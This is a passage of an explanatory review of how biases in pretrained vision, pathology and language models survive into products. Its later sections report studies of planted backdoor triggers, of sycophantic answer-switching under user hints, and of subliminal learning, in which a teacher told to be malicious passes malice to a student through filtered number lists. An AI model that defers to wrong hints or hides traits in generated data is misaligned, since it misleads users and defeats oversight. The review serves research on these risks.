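| Network | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
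| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP lost 4.5 points because of the logo and the other networks lost almost none, which fits the explanation that caption matching rewards reading. On the fish pictures with people in them, Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points. The network trained with labels also lost 2.0 points, so those pictures may simply be harder. Subtracting those 2.0 points leaves a loss of 5.5 for Barlow Twins, 1.6 for SimCLR and 0.7 for CLIP. CLIP's loss is too small to say much about, even though BiLRP showed it responding to faces.

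### When better images make a model worse

A factory usually has many pictures of good products and few of defective ones, so inspection software often learns only what good products look like and flags anything that differs. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a very simple model of this kind, called D2Neighbors. It stores pictures of good products, measures the squared pixel-by-pixel distance from a new picture to the most similar stored ones, and reports a defect if the distance exceeds a threshold. On bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, its F1 score was 0.92 out of 1, and it missed 4% of the defects.

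The squared distance can be split exactly into contributions from coarse shapes and from fine grain. If the v_k are a standard set of wave patterns, from slow to rapid, then

‖x − u‖² = Σ_k (v_k · (x − u))².

Most of the score came from the defect itself, but a sizeable part came from fine grain in the background. The software that shrank the pictures created this grain by copying some pixels and skipping the ones in between.

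Kauffmann and colleagues then replaced that software with a method that blends neighbouring pixels. The pictures improved, but the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The grain had been adding to every picture's score, so the threshold was too high for pictures without it. A defective bottle could now fall below the threshold because its background was clean. Data engineers might well make such a change during a routine software update without thinking it needed a new safety test.

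D2Neighbors contains no neural network, so it shows that learning from unlabelled data can produce this flaw, but not that a downloaded backbone contains it. PatchCore, a more sophisticated model in the same experiment, does compare features from a pretrained network, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 after the same change.

### Removing the features

One possible repair is to retrain each classifier that uses the pretrained network, but this has to be repeated for every new task. Kauffmann and colleagues changed the pretrained network instead. An early layer of CLIP produces many feature maps, grids of numbers that each record where some visual pattern occurs. The researchers removed the maps that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original trucks went from 85.0% to 85.2%. For the inspection models, they blurred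 every picture slightly before processing it. This brought the F1 score after the software change to 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore.

The repair is easy, and it did not reduce accuracy on trucks. But whether a feature is a flaw depends on the product, because reading text is useless for classifying trucks and essential for a vehicle that has to obey road signs. The repair also requires someone to have discovered the flaw. The text maps could be removed because BiLRP had already revealed the reliance on text. The paper reports no similar repair for the people beside the fish, and features that describe people might be hard to remove without harming, for instance, a pedestrian detector.

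### Is the method or the data to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come less from the data than from the learning method. The fish results support this best. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the network trained with labels have the same architecture and all learned from ImageNet photographs, yet they lost 3.6, 7.5 and 2.0 points respectively, so the training task must have made much of the difference. Cropping alone doesn't explain the size of the difference, because Barlow Twins lost about twice as much as SimCLR even though they crop in much the same way.

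The evidence that CLIP's training task is responsible is weaker, because CLIP also differs from the other networks in its training images. It could hardly have learned to read logos if the captions had never repeated the words in the pictures. Ghate and colleagues' regression on CLIP-type models also suggests that the data matter, since the pretraining dataset predicted social and other associations while the architecture did not. But all their models learned by matching images to captions, so their study could not detect an effect of the training task, just as the fish comparison could not detect an effect of the dataset.

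The two findings are compatible if the task determines which of the regularities in the data a network amplifies. More data of the same kind would then do little to remove a bias that helps with the task, and a network trained on a better task would still learn any bias in the data that helps with the new task. Cancer pathology researchers have compared many pretrained networks on the same images, which makes it possible to examine this in more detail.

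### Hospital signatures

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has cut, dyed and scanned. Hospitals use different dyes, procedures and scanners, so their images differ slightly in ways unrelated to disease. Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on small tiles cut from these scans, usually without labels. When a network is trained to match two crops of the same tile, the hospital's effect on the image helps it do so, because both crops share that effect as well as the tissue, unless the random colour changes applied during training hide it.

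de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly this look affects ten public models. They took 2,000 tiles showing five types of cancer from five medical centres, and found the 50 tiles with the most similar features to each one. Their robustness index is

R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre),

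with both numbers summed over all the tiles. An index above 1 means that disease influences similarity more than the hospital does.

Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84. A simple classifier on Phikon-v2's features identified the medical centre 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83.0%. The medical centre also influenced the mistakes. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues examined the tiles that had led it there. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these tiles came from the same centre as the misclassified tile, compared with 20% expected by chance.

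Neighbours that share both a tile's class and its hospital distort the index. Suppose the ten nearest neighbours of a tumour tile from hospital A are four tumour tiles from A, two tumour tiles from B, three normal tiles from A and one normal tile from B. Six share its class and seven share its hospital, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86. The four tumour tiles from A count on both sides of the ratio and pull it towards 1, although they don't show which property made them similar.

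Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, therefore use a revised index in their benchmark, PathoROB. It counts only neighbours that match the tile in one respect and differ in the other:

RI = (same class, other hospital) / (same class, other hospital + other class, same hospital).

In the example this gives 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, on a scale from 0 (all hospital) to 1 (all disease). The benchmark covers 28 classes of tissue or disease and 34 medical centres, and all 20 models tested scored below 1. According to BIFOLD, which took part in the work, simple classifiers could identify the hospital from the models' features 88% to 98% of the time. In one case, a model classified a clearly malignant tile as normal with high confidence because the tile came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

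### The weak tail behind a good average

The revised index can still leave out most tiles. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out that a tile contributes nothing if none of its nearest neighbours is of either informative kind. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals, only 10% to 46% of the tiles counted, depending on the model, so two models' scores could be based on largely different tiles.

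They propose a margin that every tile has. For each tile, they search outward until they have found the five nearest tiles with the same class from another hospital, at an average distance d_SO, and the five nearest with another class from the same hospital, at an average distance d_OS. The margin is

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

If tiles with the same diagnosis are at distance 0.2 and tiles from the same hospital with a different diagnosis are at distance 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A negative margin means that the tiles from the same hospital are closer.

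Virchow2's median margin on Camelyon was 0.20, tied for the highest of 20 pathology models, but 12.9% of its tiles had a margin of zero or below. For Hibou-L, the weakest model, the share was 99.3%. In every model, on all three image sets, the worst tenth of the tiles had a negative average margin, so a good median would be of little benefit to a hospital whose patients fell mostly in that tenth.

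The margin also predicts how much accuracy a classifier loses when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in its training data. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each model's features while increasing that correlation. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across the three image sets. For hospitals the classifiers had not trained on, the rank correlations were 0.64 to 0.85. PathoROB's revised index predicted the losses on the training hospitals about as well, so the margin's main advantage is that it shows which tiles are at risk.

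The comparison also includes a version of DINOv2 trained on ordinary photographs. Its median margin was 0.05, higher than those of eleven of the pathology models, although it was the worst at both recognising tumours and identifying the hospital. Pretraining on tissue images evidently taught many models about hospitals as well as disease, and in some of them the hospital information came to dominate.

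Captions can help here, because a caption for a tissue image is more likely to mention the disease than the scanner. BIFOLD reports that models which combine images with text were among the most robust in PathoROB. But these models vary widely. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) measured how clearly eight models separated slides from two Spanish hospitals, where 0 means complete overlap and values near 1 mean clear separation. The lowest and highest scores, 0.028 for KEEP and 0.686 for PLIP, both came from image-text models. PLIP's image-text pairs came from Twitter, which may explain its high score, although KEEP is also nearly five times as large. The gap suggests that the training method alone does not determine how clearly a model separates hospitals.

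### Repair by fine-tuning

Developers have also begun to train hospital signatures out of existing models. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) added a small trainable component to a model, trained it on strongly altered images, and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten whole models. The PathoROB index rose for every model, and the average increased from 0.72 to 0.87.

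Their most convincing evidence concerns Phikon-v2 on Camelyon, because none of Camelyon's five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, clustering the tiles by their features produced groups that partly matched the hospitals and were unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the groups largely matched the presence of cancer and were unrelated to the hospital. The model had therefore become less sensitive to hospital differences in general, including those of hospitals absent from the fine-tuning.

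The repair did not make the models less useful. Their scores rose modestly, from 54.9 to 56.6 on a collection of slide-level tasks and from 0.398 to 0.411 in predicting gene activity. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv report a 43% improvement in performance, but they calculated that figure from the models' rankings.

The table combines the PathoROB index, averaged over three image sets, with the margins that Grisi and colleagues measured on Camelyon before any repair.

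| Model | Index | Index after fine-tuning | Median margin | Tiles at or below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 | 0.918 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.11 | 35.4% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 0.01 | 47.0% |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | −0.20 | 90.5% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | −0.21 | 93.2% |

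Atlas 2, which the company Aignostics developed with hospitals in Germany and the United States, has the highest published index. Alber, Milbich and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas 2*, report an average score of 0.928, almost the same as the 0.924 of the repaired Midnight-12k, which Waiv has released as Mascaret. Both figures come from the models' own developers, and Aignostics researchers also helped to create PathoROB. Still, the two teams obtained nearly identical scores for the older models they both tested, so the comparison seems fair. Among the unrepaired models, GenBio-PathFM arguably did best in Grisi and colleagues' comparison. It was the only one that no other model beat on both the median and the worst tenth in any of the three image sets.

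Size alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology models on eleven realistic kinds of image disturbance and found that medium-sized ones, such as Virchow2, were at least as robust as larger ones. A hospital also can't ensure robustness by choosing the most accurate classifier. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* compared 306 classifiers for a genetic feature of tumours under simulated changes in the standard tissue dyes and found only a weak relationship between accuracy and robustness.

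Even the best models remain sensitive to how a laboratory prepares its slides. On a separate test that compares features across scanners and stains, Atlas 2 scored 64.5 out of 100, and the next-best model in its main comparison scored 52.2. After fine-tuning, Phikon's index on Camelyon was only 0.244. The repaired models' higher index is a pooled figure, so the worst tenth of tiles may have improved less than the rest.

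Calculating either the index or the margin also requires knowing which hospital each tile came from. Hospitals differ in several ways, including their scanners, dyes and patients, and a high score doesn't show which of these differences a model has stopped responding to. Neither measure can detect a model's dependence on an unrecorded difference that isn't tied to the hospital, such as a difference in how long the tissue waited before a technician preserved it.

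## How bias survives fine-tuning and prompting

Hu and Prakash worry that a bias in a downloaded network will carry over to the product built on it. In the pedestrian example, the firm's own fine-tuning might overwrite the bias, but that depends largely on whether the feature behind the bias occurs in the firm's data. A classifier with only two weights can show why.

### Weights that fine-tuning never changes

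The argument comes from Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* It concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a classifier decides whether a patch of a street image contains a pedestrian. The first feature measures how much the patch resembles a person, from −1 to 1. The second is 1 if the patch contains a zebra crossing and 0 if it doesn't. Pretraining on city streets, where people often stand on crossings, has produced the weights (2, 1.5). The classifier converts the score w · x into a probability:

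σ(w · x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · x)).

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly after each image. If y is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size, then

new w = w − η (σ(w · x) − y) x.

The expression in brackets is a single number, the error on that image, so every adjustment to the weights is a multiple of the input x. Suppose the firm fine-tunes on rural roads without zebra crossings, so that the second feature is always 0. For a clearly visible pedestrian, x = (1, 0) and y = 1. The score is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the error is −0.12. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.5 × 0.12 × 1 = 0.06, while the second changes by 0.5 × 0.12 × 0 = 0 and stays at exactly 1.5, even after a million such images.

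Suppose the first weight ends up at 2.5. A shadow that looks slightly unlike a person has a first feature of −0.2. On a rural road its score is 2.5 × (−0.2) = −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38, so the classifier correctly does not detect a person. On a zebra crossing the same shadow scores −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73, and the car may brake unnecessarily. Test images from rural roads would not reveal the problem, because they contain no crossings either.

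The same holds for combinations of features. If a direction v is at right angles to every new training input x (v · x = 0), fine-tuning leaves v · w unchanged. Such directions must exist whenever there are fewer training images than features. A ResNet-50 backbone produces 2,048 features, so continuing to train a linear classifier on 500 images leaves its weights unchanged along at least 1,548 independent directions.

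### What breaks the result

Many training programs use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where λ is a small constant. No training image pushes an unused weight back up, so it shrinks, but usually slowly. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, 10,000 steps reduce the weight of 1.5 only to 1.43. One of Salman and colleagues' experiments used about 100 steps of fine-tuning with even weaker decay, which would shrink an unused weight by well under 0.1%.

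New data in which the feature varies independently of the label work much faster. Suppose the firm adds pictures of crossings, half with pedestrians and half without. The shadow on the crossing has x = (−0.2, 1) and y = 0. Its probability of 0.73 is now an error, and one step lowers the second weight by 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.37. A pedestrian on a crossing, with x = (1, 1), already has a probability of 0.98, so that image raises the weight by only 0.01. The weight falls until crossings have little influence on the answer. But if the firm adds only crossings with people on them, the weight grows.

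Deep networks are more complicated because their features come from earlier layers with their own weights. Developers often freeze these layers and train only a new last layer. The new layer starts from random numbers rather than inherited weights, so the derivation does not strictly apply. A bias can still persist because the frozen features respond to crossings as before. If a feature responds to both people and crossings, a new layer trained to detect people will rely on it and respond to crossings as a side effect. Training all the layers can change how the features respond, even to patterns absent from the new data, because many patterns share the same weights. The derivation therefore explains how a bias can survive, but measuring how often this happens requires experiments.

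### Planted squares

Salman and colleagues pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged, and trained a network on the result. They then fine-tuned it for other tasks, such as recognising flowers, food or cars, on images without any squares. To measure what remained of the bias, they took the test images that the new classifier C got right, added the square to each (an operation T), and counted how many it now got wrong:

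attack success rate = P( C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y ).

A square can cause some errors just by covering part of the picture, so the researchers repeated the whole experiment with a network pretrained on unaltered photographs.

When they retrained only the last layer, the planted bias consistently raised the error rate across the new tasks. It still did when they retrained every layer, but by less. The second result may partly reflect their choice of network, ResNet-18. They also tried several other designs on one of the tasks, and the square affected all of them less when every layer was retrained.

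The pretrained network was more sensitive to the square when more of the dog pictures carried it, but after fine-tuning there was no clear trend. A supplier's assurance that a pattern is rare in its training data is therefore weak evidence that the pattern will be harmless in the finished product.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding squares to the fine-tuning images at random, so that the presence of a square was unrelated to the class. This removed the bias when they retrained the whole network, but some of it remained when they froze the early layers.

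### People, faces and tennis balls

Real street images don't have yellow squares in the corner, so the researchers also tested natural features. They trained a network to distinguish dogs from cats on photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 new pictures of each animal with no people in them. The network was still highly sensitive to people, whichever layers they retrained. As in the zebra crossing example, the new data did not contain the correlation, but they also gave the network no opportunity to unlearn it.

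In another experiment, Salman and colleagues trained a network to classify faces as old or young. Of the 5,000 old faces, 4,000 were men, and of the 5,000 young faces, 4,000 were women. After fine-tuning on 10,000 women, half of them old and half young, the network still tended to classify men as old. They then added men to the fine-tuning data, keeping equal numbers of old and young people in each sex. Even after they retrained all the layers, the network was more sensitive to gender than one without the biased pretraining. The appendix reports the same outcome for every mixture of men and women, although it and the main text give different mixtures for one of the graphs.

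Balanced data thus removed the effect of the yellow square but not the link between gender and age. The researchers do not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the square is a compact pattern with no other use, whereas the cues to a person's gender, such as hair and skin, overlap with the cues to age, so a network can hardly stop using them.

The researchers planted or exaggerated the bias in the earlier experiments, but the last set used ordinary networks trained on ImageNet. Pasting a round yellow shape onto a photograph makes such a network more likely to label it "tennis ball", and a wire mesh pattern makes "chain-link fence" more likely. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned these networks on 50,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, which has no class for tennis balls or fences, then pasted the same patterns onto the test pictures. The fine-tuned networks' predictions shifted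 heavily towards particular classes, while those of networks trained only on CIFAR-10 remained spread almost evenly.

This evidence comes closest to the situation of a firm using a downloaded backbone, because nobody had put the bias there on purpose. It also shows that even a fairly large fine-tuning set doesn't protect against the bias if the relevant pattern is missing from it. The experiment establishes that the dependence exists, but because the pasted patterns look quite unlike anything in a normal photograph, it gives little indication of how many mistakes the dependence would cause in everyday use.

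| Bias in the pretrained network | Fine-tuning data | Last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square means dog | No squares | Persists | Persists, but weaker |
| Yellow square means dog | Squares at random | Partly persists | Removed |
| People mean dog | No people | Persists | Persists |
| Men are old, women are young | Women only, ages balanced | Persists | Persists |
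| Men are old, women are young | Both sexes, ages balanced | Persists | Persists |
| Yellow disc, wire mesh | Neither object | Persists | Persists |

### Correcting the bias with new data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They pretrained one network to tell men from women, which gave it strongly gendered features, and three control networks on other attributes, such as whether a person wears a hat. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 faces to recognise one of eleven attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the attribute whom the network wrongly labels as having it.

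The gendered network ended up more biased than the most biased control for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven. Inherited bias mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few fine-tuning images. The gendered and control networks became equally biased after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

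A small change to the fine-tuning data could have much of the same effect. In one experiment, women initially made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in both the fine-tuning and test data. Wang and Russakovsky then varied that share in the fine-tuning data only. AUC in the table is the probability that the network scores a random face with the attribute higher than a random face without it. A negative difference means more false positives among men.

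| Women among fine-tuning faces with eye bags | AUC | Difference in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test data | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The change to 30% cut the bias by about two fifths with no visible drawback, and the change to 40% nearly eliminated it with a small drawback. Developers who cannot collect more pictures can give extra weight to the ones they have. That also helped, but less. At 40%, the difference was −0.17.

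The approach also worked for subgroups underrepresented in the pretraining data. Most ImageNet photographs come from richer countries, where soap is more likely to come in a pump bottle than as a bar. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned an ImageNet network on 128 pictures of household objects, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection. On Dollar Street test pictures it scored 8.4%, compared with 13.1% for a network pretrained on more diverse images. When they raised the Dollar Street share of the fine-tuning set to 20%, the ImageNet network scored 21.7%. All three scores are too low for a usable product, but they suggest that a dozen well-chosen pictures can matter more than the choice of pretrained network.

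Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze layers. That can explain only part of the difference, since several of the biases persisted when Salman and colleagues retrained every layer. The content of the fine-tuning data probably matters more. Wang and Russakovsky's face images included both men and women, so training could correct the influence of gender, while CIFAR-10 contained nothing that could correct the response to a yellow disc. The age experiment fits this explanation less well, because the bias remained after fine-tuning on a balanced set of 10,000 faces. The tasks, networks and training settings all differed between the studies, so a company can't use either study to work out how many images its own project will need.

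The correction also requires developers to know what they are correcting. To change the share of women among people with bags under their eyes, they have to suspect that gender matters and label every face by gender. The firm whose detector responds to zebra crossings can fix it with a few hundred pictures of empty crossings, but only if someone suspects that crossings affect the detector. Removing features from the network, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with CLIP's response to text, also requires knowing about the bias first. Wang and Russakovsky add that a real task will involve many biases at once, and that correcting one may worsen another.

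The type of pretraining may affect how much bias remains after fine-tuning. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023) measured how similar a network's features for objects such as cars and surfboards are to its features for men and for women, then compared the rankings of these similarities before and after fine-tuning. Networks pretrained with labels on large datasets tended to keep their original associations, whatever the new task. Self-supervised networks kept fewer. Fine-tuning on a larger dataset was also more likely to introduce new gender associations, so more data can replace an inherited bias with a new one. The study covers only six networks, and because it measures features, it does not show how the associations affect the networks' decisions.

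### Bias under prompting

Developers often adapt a language model without training it, by writing a prompt that contains instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so any bias in them remains, and what matters is whether it shows in the answers.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested this on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 3,160 sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The carpenter called the nurse because he was late", and determined which occupation the model matched with the pronoun. In half of the sentences, grammar and context settle the answer. In the other half either occupation is possible. For each occupation, the researchers calculated

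selection bias = (rate of choosing it when the pronoun is male) − (rate when the pronoun is female).

If a model chooses "carpenter" in 80% of the sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", its bias for carpenters is +50 percentage points. The researchers measured this bias both from the probabilities the model gives to each continuation of the plain text and from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The correlation between the two sets of biases over 40 occupations was at least 0.94 for every model. On a separate set of questions about other traits, the lowest correlations for any model were 0.99 for socioeconomic status, 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

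A high correlation means that the pattern of biases stays the same, but their size can still change. If a prompt cut every occupation's bias to a tenth, the correlation would be a perfect 1. For Llama 3 70B, the largest model, a simple prompt reduced the average bias, ignoring direction, from 22.0 points to 9.9, although the correlation was 0.94. For Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, the average fell from 36.9 points to 27.8. Nearly all of that improvement came from sentences with a definite answer, where the bias dropped from 27.7 to 7.3. The bias rose slightly in sentences where either occupation was possible.

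Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, although the word "transfer" in their account could suggest one. Both measurements come from the same model, so a strong correlation is less surprising than it would be between two separately trained models. It still contradicts the idea that bias in the original model is unimportant, which could be inferred from several earlier studies that found little correlation between the biases of a pretrained language model and those of its fine-tuned versions. Those studies concerned an older type of model that fills in missing words, and they measured bias differently before and after adaptation, which could have hidden a real relationship.

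Writing better prompts helped unevenly. Llama 3 8B's average bias fell to 15.1 points when the prompt included 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes, concentrated on the occupations where the model was most biased. Two methods that prompt the model to examine and correct its own answer made the bias slightly worse. The most effective method was to ask the question with neutral placeholders in place of the relevant words, then ask it again with the original words. This lowered the average bias to 5.7 points and the correlation to 0.69, but with the same method the correlation was still 0.95 for Mistral 7B and 0.93 for Falcon 40B.

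The researchers also tried beginning the prompt with a false generalisation, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. This reduced the average bias to 9.3 points, but the correlation was −0.47, which means the model now tended to err in the opposite direction. Developers would be unlikely to want this fix in a product. Those who rely on prompts need to measure the remaining bias in their own model and task, since a prompt that works for one model may do little for another.

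### Where in training language-model biases arise

A language model is usually trained in stages before release. Pretraining on web text produces a base model. Post-training then makes it useful as an assistant, typically by fine-tuning it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then rewarding better answers. A firm may download the model after either stage, so it matters which stage produced a given bias.

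Most of the evidence suggests that language models acquire social stereotypes during pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved copies of language models from different moments in training. It tested them on paired sentences, such as one describing Italians as lazy and one describing them as diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% would mean no overall preference. In OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model with a billion parameters, the score rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. It then changed little through the remaining stages of training.

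The timing suggests that a model learns stereotypes in the same way as it learns which words go together. To check this, Yahia and colleagues measured how often the words in each sentence pair occur together in the pretraining text, using

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which is positive when words a and b occur together more often than chance would produce. The models leaned more towards the stereotype when its words had the stronger association in the text. This relationship was absent at the start of training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards. It remained after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length, but it is still a correlation. They did not remove the associations from the text and train again.

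They compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of data, and the results give little hope of a simple remedy. Leaving out pages from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both sets of test sentences, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two sets. Across ten models that differed only in their random seed, the overall score on one set varied by 3.9 percentage points, and the score for physical appearance varied by 19.4. A firm that tests one version of a model for one stereotype may therefore learn little about the next version, even if the supplier has made no substantial changes.

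To see whether post-training changes a bias internally, Yahia and colleagues added noise to the word that names the social group, which disrupts the stereotype. They then restored the model's original internal values one position at a time and recorded where this brought the stereotype back. Values from the base model restored the stereotype in the post-trained model about as well as its own values did, and vice versa, so post-training had evidently left most of the relevant mechanism in place.

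Their evidence supports the claim that the usual post-training does not remove these biases. It does not establish their stronger conclusion that effective debiasing requires changes to pretraining, because a post-training method designed to remove the biases might work. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the main tests measure the probability the models assign to given sentences, because early copies of the models could not answer questions reliably.

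In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment more favourably when the text gives its survival rate instead of its death rate. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction data, three times for each combination, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Models that shared a pretrained base resembled each other more than models that shared fine-tuning data. On a scale where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfect grouping, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028.

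Both scores are low, so the base explains only part of the pattern. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in pretraining text, and the comparison cannot separate the two. But the researchers found the same ordering in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

Testing only the base model can miss a bias that appears after fine-tuning. In Itzhak and colleagues' experiments, OLMo scored 0.00 before fine-tuning on a test of whether a believable conclusion distorts a model's judgement of an invalid argument, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. After its usual fine-tuning, it scored 0.53. They interpret this as a latent tendency that pretraining creates and fine-tuning brings out.

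Some biases arise mainly in post-training. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied seven irrelevant cues that can change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. These include a user's remark such as "I think the answer is C", an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fabricated earlier reply by the model. The researchers counted the cases in which a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.

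| Model family | Switched answers, base model | Switched answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

A base model may be able to answer fewer questions, so rates give a fairer comparison than counts. Gupta and colleagues calculated rates for OLMo 2, whose developers have published the model at each stage of training. Among the questions that the model could answer without a cue, the share of switched answers rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The result covers only one family of models, and the test required a single-letter answer with no reasoning, so a model that reasons first may behave differently.

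Qwen is the exception. Its base model followed the cues more often than its post-trained model did. Qwen's developers used earlier post-trained models to select and write some of the pretraining text. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have introduced the tendency, but their comparison can't test that. If they are right, a base model may have biases that come from the post-training of earlier models.

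The studies by Yahia and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues found different patterns in the same model family, OLMo 2, because they examined different kinds of bias. Stereotypes are associations between words, which a model absorbs as it learns to predict text. Deferring to a user's mistaken hint is more plausibly a by-product of training a model to be responsive to users. A firm that wants to know what biases it has inherited therefore needs information about both stages of training, and a test of the base model cannot replace a test of the version it will use.

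### Traits that the data do not visibly contain

Firms also train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This practice is called distillation. Mansour and Heckel showed that generated text carries recognisable traces of its origin. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that such text can also pass on a behaviour that no reader would notice in it. They called this subliminal learning.

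*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, usually a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. In some cases, the student then names cats much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

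Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, offer an explanation of how numbers can carry a preference. For a reply r to a request p, they define the preference gap as

G = log P(r | biased instruction, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p).

A reply has a positive gap if the biased instruction makes it more likely. Suppose the teacher has two possible replies, each with a probability of 0.5 under a neutral instruction, and the biased instruction changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The gaps are log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The average gap over the replies that the biased teacher produces is 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.02. This average is positive whenever the instruction changes the probabilities, even though many individual replies have a negative gap.

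Each list of numbers therefore pushes the student very slightly, on average, towards the state that the biased instruction would have produced. For single lists, Liu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27 between a list's gap and the change it caused in the student. But over 200 training steps, groups of lists with larger gaps moved the student further, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. Harmful traits can also be passed on this way. When the teacher was instructed to be malicious, 29.55% of the student's valid responses were malicious after it had trained only on numbers.

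There are important limits. The effect is much weaker when teacher and student are different models, because the student then recognises less of the signal. Nief and colleagues also found it to be fragile. They used LoRA, a common and cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix W₀ alone and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A.

Here B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complicated the change can be. Transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and weak or absent at very low and very high ranks. In the openly available models tested, it disappeared when all the weights were trained.

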